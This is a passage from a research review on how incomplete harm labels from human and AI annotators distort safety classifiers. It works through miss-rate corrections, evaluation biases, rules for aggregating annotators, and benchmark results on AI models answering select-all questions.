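In the closest follow-up, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven AI models under 12 task designs and re-analysed the human labels from 2022 for comparison. They estimated that presenting the two harms together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the AI models' rate by 2.7. They also calculated that the human rate had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across the five forms, while ordinary sampling error with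 3,000 tweets would be only about 0.9 points. A margin of error that ignores the form can therefore make an estimate of how common a harm is look far more precise than it is. Because the study re-analysed old human labels, it can't show whether the original effect would appear again with new annotators. Reiter and colleagues also trained no classifiers.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, collected new human labels. They varied the instructions for rating offensiveness and for classifying emotions, and had ten people label each item under each version. People's answers shifted most when the set of labels changed, for example when alternatives replaced the original labels. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than they affected AI models. The result for reversed order is some evidence against a strong primacy effect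 in annotation, but annotators in this study chose a single label. Having to find the one best answer gives annotators a reason to read the whole list, which they may not have if they can mark the first harm and submit.

Projects with longer category lists sometimes use several formats without comparing them. For *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), six experts picked the single most salient category for each training prompt, while ten experts marked all applicable categories for each validation and test prompt. The team chose single labels for training because full labelling was too expensive. The two sets also differ in their prompts and number of experts, so any difference in the labels could have causes other than format. Having some experts label the same prompts in both ways would have allowed a useful comparison of the formats.

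As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to check-all and forced-choice versions of a long harm list. Rare harms would make such an experiment harder, but still possible. Suppose a harm applies to 3% of posts and the check-all list loses a third of that harm's labels. With 9,000 labels per form, as in the 2023 experiment, the drop from 3% to 2% would be about four times its standard error if the labels were independent, and somewhat less after allowing for repeated labels from the same people. The forced-choice group would have much more work, because 14 categories require seven times as many answers per post as two.

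The gap on a list of 14 categories could be larger or smaller than the 4 to 6 points that Kern and colleagues found. It should be wider because annotators can overlook categories on a list that long, which they could hardly do with two. But part of the gap they found may come from annotators choosing between hate speech and offensive language, which are unusually easy to confuse. When harms are easy to tell apart, such as a threat and a leaked home address, annotators using a check-all list may miss fewer labels through confusion and more because they stop looking.

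## How unmarked harms distort a safety classifier

A classifier trained on check-all labels treats every unchecked box as an example of content without that harm, whatever the annotator's reason for leaving it blank. How much this distorts the classifier depends on how many blanks are wrong and which posts they are on. We can calculate the effect for any assumed miss rate, but researchers have rarely measured actual miss rates for harm labels, so the worked examples use assumed rates.

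### What the classifier learns

Take one category, such as privacy violations, and let p(x) be the probability that it applies to a post with content x. Even a perfect reader would often put this below 1, because the text may not show whether an address is a home or a shop. Let m be the miss rate, and suppose for now that annotators never mark a category that doesn't apply. They then mark the category only when it applies and they don't miss it:

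probability of a mark = (1 − m) × p(x)

Most classifiers learn by adjusting their scores to minimise a penalty called log loss, or binary cross-entropy. For a group of similar posts, the penalty is smallest when the score equals the share of posts that have the label. If 100 similar posts all reveal a home address but annotators marked only 60 of them, the best score is 0.6. With enough data, a well-fitted classifier therefore learns (1 − m)p(x) instead of p(x), where p(x) is the probability that post x contains the harm and m is the probability that annotators leave a harm unmarked when it is present.

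The error matters once a developer turns scores into decisions, for example by flagging every post that scores above 0.5. With a miss rate of 0.4, a post scores above 0.5 only if p(x) is greater than 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A post with an 80% chance of violating someone's privacy scores 0.48 and is not flagged.

| Miss rate | Highest possible score | True probability needed to score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
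| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No post scores high enough |

If annotators miss a harm half the time, a perfectly fitted classifier never flags it. The classifier still ranks posts correctly, because the missed labels multiply every score by the same number, which doesn't change their order. ROC-AUC therefore stays the same even if balanced accuracy falls, which fits the results of Kern and colleagues' check-all model for hate speech.

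The 0.83 cut-off won't hold for every classifier, because developers often weight marked examples more heavily than unmarked ones. If marked examples count w times as much, a weighted score of 0.5 corresponds to an unweighted score of 1/(1 + w). A weight of about 2.3 lowers the cut-off on the unweighted score to 0.3, which cancels the effect of a 0.4 miss rate.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on seven harm categories and gave marked examples of rare categories a weight of up to 12. Removing the weights from one of the models reduced the share of harmful prompts it blocked from 49% to 26%, and false alarms on harmless prompts from 17% to 9%. They added the weights because some harms were rare in the data, but such weights would also make up for some missed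 labels.

### Correcting for a known miss rate

A developer who knows the miss rate can undo the distortion, provided the rate is the same for every post that contains the harm:

p(x) = score / (1 − m)

A score of 0.48 then becomes 0.8 again. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 leads to the same decisions.

This correction comes from Elkan and Noto's *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but weren't in it yet. Every protein in the database belonged there, while one outside it might or might not. Similarly, if annotators make no false marks, every harm marked on a check-all list is present, while an unmarked harm might or might not be. In a simulation, Elkan and Noto labelled only a fifth of the positive examples, a miss rate of 0.8. They estimated the labelled share at 0.193 using just 20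 labelled examples, and the corrected classifier behaved much like one trained on complete labels.

They also proposed correcting the training data instead of the scores. With a miss rate of 0.4, a post that had a 0.8 probability of containing the harm before annotation still has a 0.62 probability if it is left unmarked. The developer can include the post in the training data twice, as a harmful example with a weight of 0.62 and as a harmless one with a weight of 0.38.

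Both versions need scores that are accurate as probabilities. Some classifiers need an extra adjustment to produce such scores, so *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the division method as "not always robust."

The developer also has to know the miss rate, which can't be calculated from the labels alone. If annotators marked privacy violations in 6% of posts, they may have found every violation, or 12% of posts may contain one and annotators missed half. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that methods for estimating the rate therefore assume that as many blanks as possible are misses. For a harm that really is rare, that assumption could make annotators look much less careful than they were.

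Elkan and Noto's own estimate is the average score of the labelled examples in a held-out set. It works if the content of those examples leaves no doubt that they are positive, but harm labels often involve doubt. If the marked posts have an average true probability of 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.4, their average score is 0.48, and the developer would wrongly infer a miss rate of 0.52. The corrected threshold would be too low, and the classifier would flag posts with a true probability as low as 0.4. It is safer to have careful reviewers relabel a sample of posts, including unmarked ones.

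### When misses depend on the content

Dividing by a constant assumes that annotators are equally likely to miss a harm wherever it appears. Suppose instead that they tend to mark only one harm per post. Out of 1,000 posts, 100 contain a threat and 100 contain a home address, with 10 posts containing both. Annotators mark every threat, but they mark an address only when there is no threat. They miss only 10% of the addresses, but no post is labeled with both harms.

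A classifier that fits these labels learns that a threat rules out a privacy violation. It gives a post containing an address a privacy score of 1 if the post has no threat and 0 if it does. Dividing the score by a correction factor can't fix this, because 0 divided by any nonzero number is still 0. A privacy filter would therefore let through the posts in which the address is probably most dangerous.

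The correction also fails under a less extreme pattern. In the early-stopping model, annotators missed 10% of addresses in posts with no other harm and 66% in posts with all three harms, or about 16% overall.

| Post that certainly contains an address | Score learned from the labels | Score divided by 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Address only | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Address, threat and insult | 0.34 | 0.40 |

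The first corrected score is impossible as a probability, and the second is still too low for the filter to flag the post. Elkan and Noto point out that corrected scores can't exceed 1 if the assumptions hold, so a value like 1.07 suggests that they don't. The posts are also in the wrong order. A post with no other harm and only a 50% chance of containing a home address scores 0.45 before correction, which ranks it above a post that certainly contains an address but also contains a threat.

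Forms that allow only one category create a similar problem even when annotators are careful. If annotators pick one of a post's harms at random, the threat, the insult and the address in the example post each have a one-in-three chance of being labeled. The classifier learns a score of 1/3 for each, so it flags none of them at a threshold of 0.5. A post that contains only an insult scores 1 for insult. If annotators always choose the most striking harm, the threat scores 1 and the other two score 0. In either case, a system that reports only the highest-scoring category would name one real harm and miss the others.

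Some recent safety classifiers learn from single-category labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains a classifier of the same name on labels from GPT-4.1, which assigned one of 14 harm categories to each unsafe item. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes the result of such labeling in Latent Hatred, an older hate-speech dataset where each post has one category although many fit several. For example, one post is labeled "white grievance" although it would fit better under incitement. An incitement classifier would learn from that post as a negative example.

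Da Cruz Filho and colleagues give the clearest example of how missing second labels affect trained classifiers. Their training labels came mostly from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier made by Meta, and only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training set had two categories. One of the new models wrote its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does, and never named two categories on the test set. Other models gave each category its own score, and two or three categories passed the threshold in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. Scoring each category separately therefore allows a classifier to report a second harm even when its training labels almost never include one. But the test set can't show whether those extra categories were correct, since every item in it had at most one. Because the training labels also came from a model, the results show the effect of missing second labels, not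 how often human annotators leave them out.

### Methods for learning from incomplete labels

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem in images, where a photograph may show several objects but have a label for only one. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) explains that training can't ignore the blanks, because the classifier would then learn from positive labels alone and could end up predicting every label for every image. The simplest solution, which check-all lists already impose, is to treat every blank as a "no" and accept that some of those labels will be wrong.

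Newer methods try to identify which blanks are wrong. *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) reviews several approaches:

- A model guesses the missing labels, and the classifier then trains on its guesses, which are known as pseudo-labels.
- The classifier uses relationships between categories to infer labels that may be missing.
- The training penalty gives less weight to blanks that look unreliable, or ignores them.

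*DiCaP* (2025) refines the first approach by weighting each guess by how likely it is to be right. On one standard image collection, this beat the next-best method by an average of 2.9%.

These gains may not carry over to harm labels. *A Survey on Incomplete Multi-label Learning* (2024) reports that existing methods assume labels go missing at random, whereas real annotators often label familiar things first and leave out what is hard to recognise. If annotators usually leave out second harms, a classifier that learns relationships between categories from their labels will learn that harms rarely occur together. A model trained on the same labels and then used to predict the missing ones will probably repeat the omissions.

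*On the Necessity of World Knowledge for Mitigating Missing Labels* (2024) proves that supervised training can't restore labels that are missing from an entire region of the data. For example, if no annotator recognises a new coded slur, a classifier can't learn from the labels that it is hateful. A language model trained on other text containing the slur might still be able to supply the label.

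Some researchers no longer assume that labels go missing at random. One approach estimates a separate chance of labelling for each example, but this requires knowing what affects that chance. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a weaker assumption about how labels go missing, so developers don't have to estimate these chances. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) deals with images whose single label names a salient object, which is probably the closest match to an annotator who marks the threat and stops. Harm annotation may be harder, because an annotator can easily see a second object in a photograph once someone points it out, but may not agree that a remark is hateful.

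### Test sets with the same gaps

Developers often split one labelled dataset into a training set and a test set, so both have the same kinds of omissions. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful posts, but annotators marked only 60 of them. One classifier flags 80 of the 100 and nothing else. If the labels are missing at random, 48 of those 80 posts were marked, and the other 32 count as false alarms. Another classifier flags only the 60 marked posts, exactly reproducing the annotators' omissions.

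| | Classifier that flags 80 posts | Classifier that flags the 60 marked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 60% | 100% |
| Measured recall | 80% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 80% | 60% |

A developer who trusts the test set will choose the classifier that misses twice as many harmful posts. The better classifier catches 80% of both marked and unmarked harmful posts, so its measured recall is correct. Its measured precision is its true precision multiplied by 1 − m, so dividing the measured 60% by 0.6 gives the true figure of 100%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows more generally how to correct such measures if we know what share of the unlabelled examples are positive.

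For the classifier that copies the omissions, dividing by 0.6 gives a precision of 167%. The correction fails because whether this classifier detects a harm depends on whether the annotators marked it. Classifiers trained on the same annotators' work will probably fall between these two extremes.

Corrected measures can also be very unstable. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) tested a correction for recall on artificial data with 100 categories and a known miss rate. When too small a share of the labels survived, the corrected estimate varied so much that the uncorrected one was closer to the truth.

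An incomplete test set can also reward models for outputting few labels. *From Lazy to Prolific* (2024) found that F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, could favour these "lazy" models when the test data had few correct labels per item. That study was not about harm, but the test set used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues would have the same effect. It gives each harmful item only one category, so a model that correctly names a second harm gets a false positive for it.

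Ghosh and colleagues used a more lenient measure for the classifier they trained on AEGIS2.0. They grouped related categories into themes, counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the right theme, and reported accuracy of up to 94%. This avoids penalising a model for predicting "hate" when the label is "profanity", but it doesn't test whether the model finds every harm in a post.

Software that searches for label errors may not find the missing labels either. It usually trains a model on the labels and flags items where the model's predictions strongly disagree with them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, reports that this method failed because the errors were common and went in the same direction in the training and test sets. The model learned the errors and was confident in the wrong labels. The auditors concluded that they needed human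 review to establish the error rate. The same could happen with safety data if annotators regularly leave second harms unmarked.

### Combining several annotators

Collecting several labels per post helps only if the rule for combining them suits the miss rate. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each marks a harm that applies with probability q. A majority vote keeps the label if all three mark it or exactly two do, while an "any annotator" rule loses it only if all three miss it:

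majority: q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

any annotator: 1 − (1 − q)³

| Chance that each annotator marks the harm | Majority keeps it | "Any annotator" keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 78% |

If each annotator marks a harm that is present with probability q, a majority vote keeps more of these labels than a single annotator when q is above 0.5 and fewer when q is below 0.5. Adding annotators increases the difference in both cases. With five people, the majority keeps 84% of the labels when q is 0.7, but only 32% when q is 0.4. A majority vote therefore widens the gap between harms that annotators notice easily and harms they tend to overlook.

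The "any annotator" rule keeps more real harms than a majority vote, but also more mistakes. Suppose a harm applies to 3% of posts, and each of three annotators independently finds it with probability 0.4 and falsely marks 2% of the other posts. The "any annotator" rule then correctly labels 2.4% of all posts and falsely labels 5.7%, so about 70% of its labels are wrong. A majority vote correctly labels 1.1% of posts and falsely labels 0.1%. Its labels are mostly right but miss nearly two thirds of the harmful posts. Neither set of labels would be good for training without further checks.

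These figures assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but some posts are difficult for everyone. Suppose half the insults in a dataset are obvious, and each annotator marks them with probability 0.95. The other half are obscure, and each annotator marks them with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but a majority vote keeps 71% of the labels instead of 78%. It keeps 99% of the obvious insults and only 43% of the obscure ones, so the classifier gets few examples of the insults that are hardest to recognise. A shared cause of mistakes, such as the same category order on every annotator's screen, has a similar effect.

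Developers can train on the share of annotators who marked each harm instead of reducing the answers to a single yes or no. The expected label is then still (1 − m)p(x), so the correction for a constant miss rate still works. If they use a majority vote, they need the miss rate of the vote itself. With three annotators who miss harms independently, the vote's miss rate for harms that certainly apply is 22% when each annotator misses 30%, and 65% when each misses 60%.

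Wang and colleagues kept some of the disagreement between three AI judges on the requests and answers in SafeAtlas-VL instead of taking a majority vote. They sorted the judges' 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, using datasets with known labels to check how often items with each combination were unsafe. When people compared pairs of items from different levels, they put them in the opposite order only 11% of the time. The levels preserve doubt about how unsafe an item is, but not about which harms it contains.

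### Why the overall "unsafe" label suffers less

A post counts as unsafe if an annotator marks any of its harms. If a post contains three harms and the annotator misses each with probability 0.4, independently of the others, they miss all three 0.4³ ≈ 6% of the time. The rate is 16% for a post with two harms and 40% for a post with one. The overall label is therefore much more reliable for posts with several harms, but when a post has only one, the label is wrong as often as the annotator misses that harm.

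How the misses occur matters as much as their number. In weak satisficing on a check-all list, an annotator who stops after the first harm still calls the post unsafe, so the damage is mostly to the categories. Strong satisficing damages the overall label too. Suppose an annotator skips a third of posts, marking them as safe, and misses each harm in the rest with probability 0.1. The miss rate for each harm is again 0.4, but the annotator now calls 33% of posts with three harms safe, compared with 6% if the misses were independent.

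A classifier can also lose this advantage if its verdict depends only on the category scores. Suppose a post has an 80% chance of containing each of three harms, and the miss rate is 0.4. The classifier would learn a score of 0.48 for each category, so it would call the post safe if the threshold for every category is 0.5. If the harms and the misses are independent, annotators would mark at least one harm in 86% of such posts. A classifier with a separate output for "unsafe" would learn a score of 0.86 and call them unsafe. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't include such an output in their classifiers, which call a prompt safe when no category passes the threshold.

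There is some evidence that overall labels are more reliable than finer ones. In *ATBench* (2026), human reviewers audited a benchmark of AI agents' actions that automated systems had labelled. They changed only 5 safe or unsafe verdicts, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels on 129 of the unsafe items. However, only 34 of those corrections concerned the type of real-world harm, while the rest concerned the source of the risk or the way the agent had failed. The errors also came from automated labelling, not from tired annotators.

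The classifiers trained by da Cruz Filho and colleagues were also better at blocking harmful prompts than at identifying the type of harm. More than 98% of the prompts they blocked in the test set were harmful, partly because harmful prompts made up about 90% of the set. But the three models with reported blocking rates, including Llama Guard 3, let through between 23% and 29% of the harmful prompts. When models missed a harm, they usually labelled the prompt safe instead of choosing the wrong category.

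### What audits of safety datasets have found

Even overall safe/unsafe labels contain many errors in some datasets. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes an AI system that judges content against written policies, examined items that the system flagged as unsafe but the benchmark labeled safe. It changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system. This reversed 14.67% of the labels in its BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

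These figures suggest that annotators missed many harms, but they are shares of all labels, not of harmful items, so they aren't miss rates. The auditors also used newer policies than the original annotators and judged each case after the system had generated its explanation. The team looked only for missed harms, so it couldn't find harmless items labeled harmful. Unsurprisingly, CourtGuard's average accuracy rose after the corrections, from 0.87 to 0.92 for its best version.

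Other reviews have found errors in both directions. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 posts on which their team's classifier disagreed with HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset. They considered 335 of the original labels doubtful. Some posts labelled "Normal" contained abuse aimed at people's identity, while some labelled "Hate speech" had no clear target. The researchers reviewed only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, so their results can't show how common errors are in the rest of the dataset.

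Relabelling doesn't always settle which label is right. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) collected new human labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, and these matched the original labels for 72% of the prompts. But the team had chosen prompts that are difficult for classifiers, and the new annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the mismatches are therefore probably due to hard cases rather than mistakes in the original labels.

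*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and used three AI models to relabel them. It accepted a label only if the models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 items, and sent the disputed items to human annotators. It also merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Merging prevents a miss when an annotator marks only one of two overlapping categories, but it doesn't help when the harms are distinct, such as a threat and a leaked address. Requiring exact agreement also doesn't catch a harm that all three models overlook.

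The main evidence against a general pattern of missed harms comes from *Protect* (2025). An AI model relabelled the training data for a set of safety classifiers and changed about 21% of the labels, mostly by removing harm labels that it judged to be false. The model's own judgments may be wrong, but the result is a reason to doubt that missing labels are always the main problem. If annotators falsely mark a share f of the posts without a harm, the basic formula becomes:

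probability of a mark = (1 − m) × p(x) + f × (1 − p(x))

With m = 0.4 and f = 0.02, a post still needs a true probability of about 0.83 to score above 0.5, so occasional false marks barely change the cut-off. But if the harm applies to only 3% of posts, slightly more than half of the marks are false. A classifier with plenty of data can average out random mistakes, but one with a few hundred marked examples may learn to reproduce them.

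Evidence on whether missing or false labels do more damage is limited. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) tested both on a classifier that sorts messages by what the user wants, and found that accuracy fell faster with missing labels than with false ones. But false labels can be very harmful if they follow a pattern. The human labels in AEGIS2.0 covered whole conversations, so a chatbot's polite refusal could be labeled "unsafe" because of the request before it. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels instead of separate labels for the answers, its F1 score for judging answers fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on one test set and from 0.79 to 0.52 on another.

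## AI models as annotators

AI models already write many harm labels, including those used to train GLiGuard and the classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues. Guard models, which screen the prompts and answers of other AI systems, also act as annotators. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes how they label a prompt or answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, and often add a harm category.

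Survey effects don't necessarily carry over to AI annotators. In the most direct comparison on harm labels, Reiter and colleagues found that presenting hate speech and offensive language together made people label fewer items offensive but made AI models label more. That test had only two categories, and most of the evidence on longer lists comes from other tasks.

### Models on select-all questions

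*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of AI models on check-all lists, with 1,604 questions that each have at least two correct answers. The questions cover reading comprehension, news, biotech events, biomedicine, law and toxicity. The toxicity questions resemble harm labelling, since the model reads a text and marks which of eight kinds of toxic content it contains.

Xu and colleagues tested 27 models released between July 2022 and April 2025. They told the models that every question had more than one correct answer and asked for all of them. OpenAI's o3 did best, choosing exactly the right set of options on 41.8% of the questions. Of the 27 models, 25 marked too few options on average. The other two, Grok 3 in its reasoning mode and Claude 3.5 Haiku, marked slightly too many.

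| Annotator | Exactly right | Precision | Recall | Options marked, compared with the correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 0.39 too few |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 0.04 too few |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | 0.18 too many |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | 1.12 too few |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | 0.60 too few |

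Llama 3.1 70B showed the pattern expected of people answering check-all lists. Nearly everything it marked was correct, but it missed about two in five of the correct options. The shortfall grew with the number of correct answers, and no model got more than 20% of the questions exactly right when more than seven options were correct.

The people in the last row were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who earned $0.84 per question and had to spend at least two minutes on each. They could look things up but couldn't use AI. Their task was harder than the models' in one respect, because Xu and colleagues added decoy options to the workers' lists to catch careless answers. Their scores also show that an average count can mislead. They missed nearly half of the correct options but marked only 0.6 too few options on average, because wrong ones made up much of the difference.

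On the toxicity questions, models marked too many categories on some texts and too few on others. Averaged over models, the count was only 0.05 too low, but the average error in either direction was 1.28 options per question, when a typical question had two or three correct answers. The average shortfall was much larger for law (1.00) and biomedicine (1.71), where questions had more than five correct answers on average. Models may not undercount much on posts with two or three harms, although they can still mark the wrong ones.

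I would be cautious about applying even the toxicity result to harm labelling. Human reviewers corrected the labels, but the original ones came from another model, the automatic toxicity scorer Perspective. Each text consisted of two halves, and a category counted as correct if its Perspective scores for the two halves added up to more than 1.5. The models were also told that every text had at least two correct categories, which gave them a reason not to stop after the first that annotators of ordinary posts don't have. The benchmark contains no harmless texts, so it can't measure how often models would label a harm that isn't there.

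These models are also old. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on select-all questions of this kind. Newer models may undercount less, but model size and release date predicted performance poorly within the benchmark. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had more exact matches than the larger Claude 3 Opus and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Asking about one option at a time

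Forced choice gets people to mark more options, so Xu and colleagues, citing the Washington State and Pew surveys, tried something similar on three models. They told the models to evaluate each option individually before answering, though the models still gave all their answers in one response. Recall became more even across the option letters, but undercounting rose from 0.25 to 0.64 options per question, and exact matches fell from 33.0% to 30.5%.

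The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. In the appendix, the option-by-option prompt begins with an instruction to "choose the best answer", while the standard prompt includes an instruction to choose all correct answers. The option-by-option prompt ends with a request for "the correct answers", but its opening could still lead a model to mark fewer options. The experiment therefore doesn't show that examining options one by one causes undercounting.

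Telling the models how many options were correct helped far more, raising exact matches to 54.0%. Giving them only the benchmark's average number of correct options lowered exact matches to 27.3%. When Xu and colleagues split each question into several questions with one correct answer each, the models got every part right for 45.5% of the original questions. This suggests that models often recognise the correct options but stop selecting at the wrong point. However, a developer can't tell a model how many harms a post contains without first labelling the post.

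Prompting a model with a separate yes/no question for each option is closer to the forced-choice format. Xu and colleagues tried this on seven models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with marking every option whose probability passed a threshold, separate prompts raised recall for six of the seven models and lowered precision for all seven. For Llama 3.1 8B, recall rose from 47% to 66% and precision fell from 80% to 70%. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 output "yes" so often that it found 90% of the correct options, but only 40% of the options it marked were correct.

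This is the trade-off survey researchers suspect in forced choice, with fewer misses but more false yeses. The answer key makes both measurable here. The comparison doesn't test format alone, though, because the small models didn't write out a list of answers in the threshold version.

Xu and colleagues also developed a method called Choice Funnel. The model picks the most likely option, the program removes it from the list, and the model picks again until it chooses "None of the above" or another stopping rule applies. Choice Funnel gave more exact matches than separate yes/no prompts for all seven models and needed less than half as many model runs, but it had lower recall for five of the seven. A developer mainly concerned about missed harms might still prefer the yes/no prompts.

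Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, compared using a separate yes/no prompt for each label with using one prompt that returned a structured answer for all labels. They used Polish texts and 24 labels for emotion and tone, including "offensive", "hurtful" and "vulgar". The structured prompt asked for true or false on every label, so both versions were forced-choice. The experiment therefore tests whether asking the questions separately helps, but provides little evidence about check-all lists.

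Without task-specific training, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, had an F1 score, averaged over labels, of 0.250 with structured answers and 0.363 with separate prompts. Langner and colleagues attribute part of the gain to fewer formatting errors, since small models often fail to produce a valid structured answer. After training on all 24 labels, the two formats performed about equally well. Gemma scored 0.712 with structured answers and 0.722 with separate prompts, while PLLuM, a larger Polish model, scored 0.812 and 0.801.

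Results for the labels closest to harm were mixed. With separate prompts, Gemma's F1 for "offensive" rose from 0.834 to 0.853, but PLLuM's fell from 0.855 to 0.808. PLLuM's F1 for "vulgar" also fell, from 0.822 to 0.707. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the labels used for scoring with a structured prompt, which may have slightly favoured the structured format. The study reports F1 but not the number of labels marked, so it can't show whether separate prompts recovered missed labels or replaced some errors with others.

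### Does the order of the categories matter?

Li, Papay and Klinger found that reversing the order of labels affected AI models more than people, but models don't necessarily favour the top of the list. In SATA-BENCH, Claude 3 Haiku was unusually reluctant to mark option A, which always came first. Gemini 2.5 had some of the most even recall across options, yet its recall for option M, the thirteenth, was about 6 points below its average. This may reflect M's late position, but it could also reflect the subject matter, because only questions with at least 13 options have an M, and many of those come from law and biomedicine, where models undercount most.

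When Xu and colleagues also shuffled the options, precision and recall fell by about 4 to 5 points for Llama 3.1 405B and by more than 34 points for Claude 3 Haiku. They interpret this as position bias. I find the larger drop hard to explain that way, because the team had already shuffled the options when it built the benchmark, and a second random order shouldn't be much harder than the first. A mismatch between the reordered options and the answer key could also cause such a drop.

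*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of an advantage for early options. The researchers gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families questions with a single correct answer among 5 to 160 options. As the list grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose early options. When the researchers moved the correct answer further down a long list, Llama 3.1 8B found it less often. The effect should be much weaker with the 10 to 20 categories in many harm lists than with 160 options. The task also allowed only one answer, so choosing an early option ruled out all the later ones.

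Some survey remedies can reveal how stable a model's labels are. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) asked three sizes of Llama 3.1 to sort 816 biomedical papers into three types. Li reordered the options, moved them within the prompt, and reversed the question by asking what the paper's main contribution was not. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed. The smallest model was the least stable, and labels for the rarest type changed most often. This matters for harm labelling, where most categories are rare. But a changed label isn't always wrong. For the rarest type, papers whose label changed were sometimes labelled more accurately than those whose label stayed the same.

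Li also proposes a reliability score. The model answers yes or no for each of k categories separately, and the probabilities of "yes" are rescaled to add up to 1. If pᵢ is the rescaled probability for category i, the score is:

R = Σ pᵢ ln(k pᵢ)

A score of 0 means the model gives all categories equal probability, which Li treats as guessing. This works when exactly one category applies, but it would fail for multi-label harm annotation. If a model confidently answered "no" to all 14 categories for a harmless post, and its probabilities of "yes" were equally small, the rescaled probabilities would all be 1/14. The score would be 0, as if the model had guessed.

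No published test seems to have varied the order of harm categories in the prompts of guard models. The prompt in *GSPR* (2025) lists the safety categories and tells the model to examine every one, but each case gets only one category label. If several harms fit, the order of the list could influence which one the model names, so a test would be useful.

Researchers could borrow the design of *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which puts the correct answer in position A for every question, then in position B, and so on. To test a guard model, they could move "Privacy Violation" through all 14 positions and count how often the model flags the address in the example post at each position. A classifier like those of da Cruz Filho and colleagues wouldn't need this test, because it has a separate output for each category and takes no list of categories as input. It could still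 learn an order effect from the model that labelled its training data.

### Similar errors with different causes

People satisfice because thinking takes effort and they have reasons to save it. A model has no wage to maximise, doesn't get tired, and isn't upset by what it reads. If each post goes into a separate prompt, the thousandth post gets the same processing as the first, so there shouldn't be a decline over a session like the one Beck and colleagues found in people who labelled tweets. A decline might occur if one prompt contains many posts, but the cause would be the length or content of the prompt.

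Xu and colleagues suspect that models mark too few options because developers mostly train and test them on questions with one correct answer. The models improved when they were given the number of correct options, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. A direct test would be to train some copies of a model on single-answer questions and others on multi-answer questions, then compare how many options they mark.

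A language model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that models writing a list of labels tend to suppress all but one label at each step. For the example post, a model might give "violence" nearly all the probability at first, and give "hate speech" a high probability only after it has written "violence".

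A low probability for "privacy" at the first step therefore doesn't mean that the model has classified the address as harmless, because it may write another label first. After each label, the model either writes another or ends the list, so stopping is a separate decision. Further training, both on examples and by reinforcement learning, strengthened the suppression. This is compatible with the explanation by Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that single-answer questions cause the suppression.

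*Koa-decision* (2026) proposes to avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of all labels in one step. In training, the model learns to spread its probability over every label that applies, so the labels don't have to be produced one after another.

Order effects in models also seem to work differently from those in people. People may miss a late option because they never look at it, whereas a language model processes the whole prompt before it answers. Lin and colleagues measured the attention, or weight, that two small models gave to each part of the list. Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later options, yet both favoured early options in their answers. Prompt length alone did not explain the loss of accuracy, because adding thousands of words of irrelevant text reduced accuracy much less than adding options did.

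The difference in causes affects which remedies are likely to work. Breaks and better pay might help people but can't help a model. Prompting a model to consider every category might not help either, if it already does so but ends its list too early.

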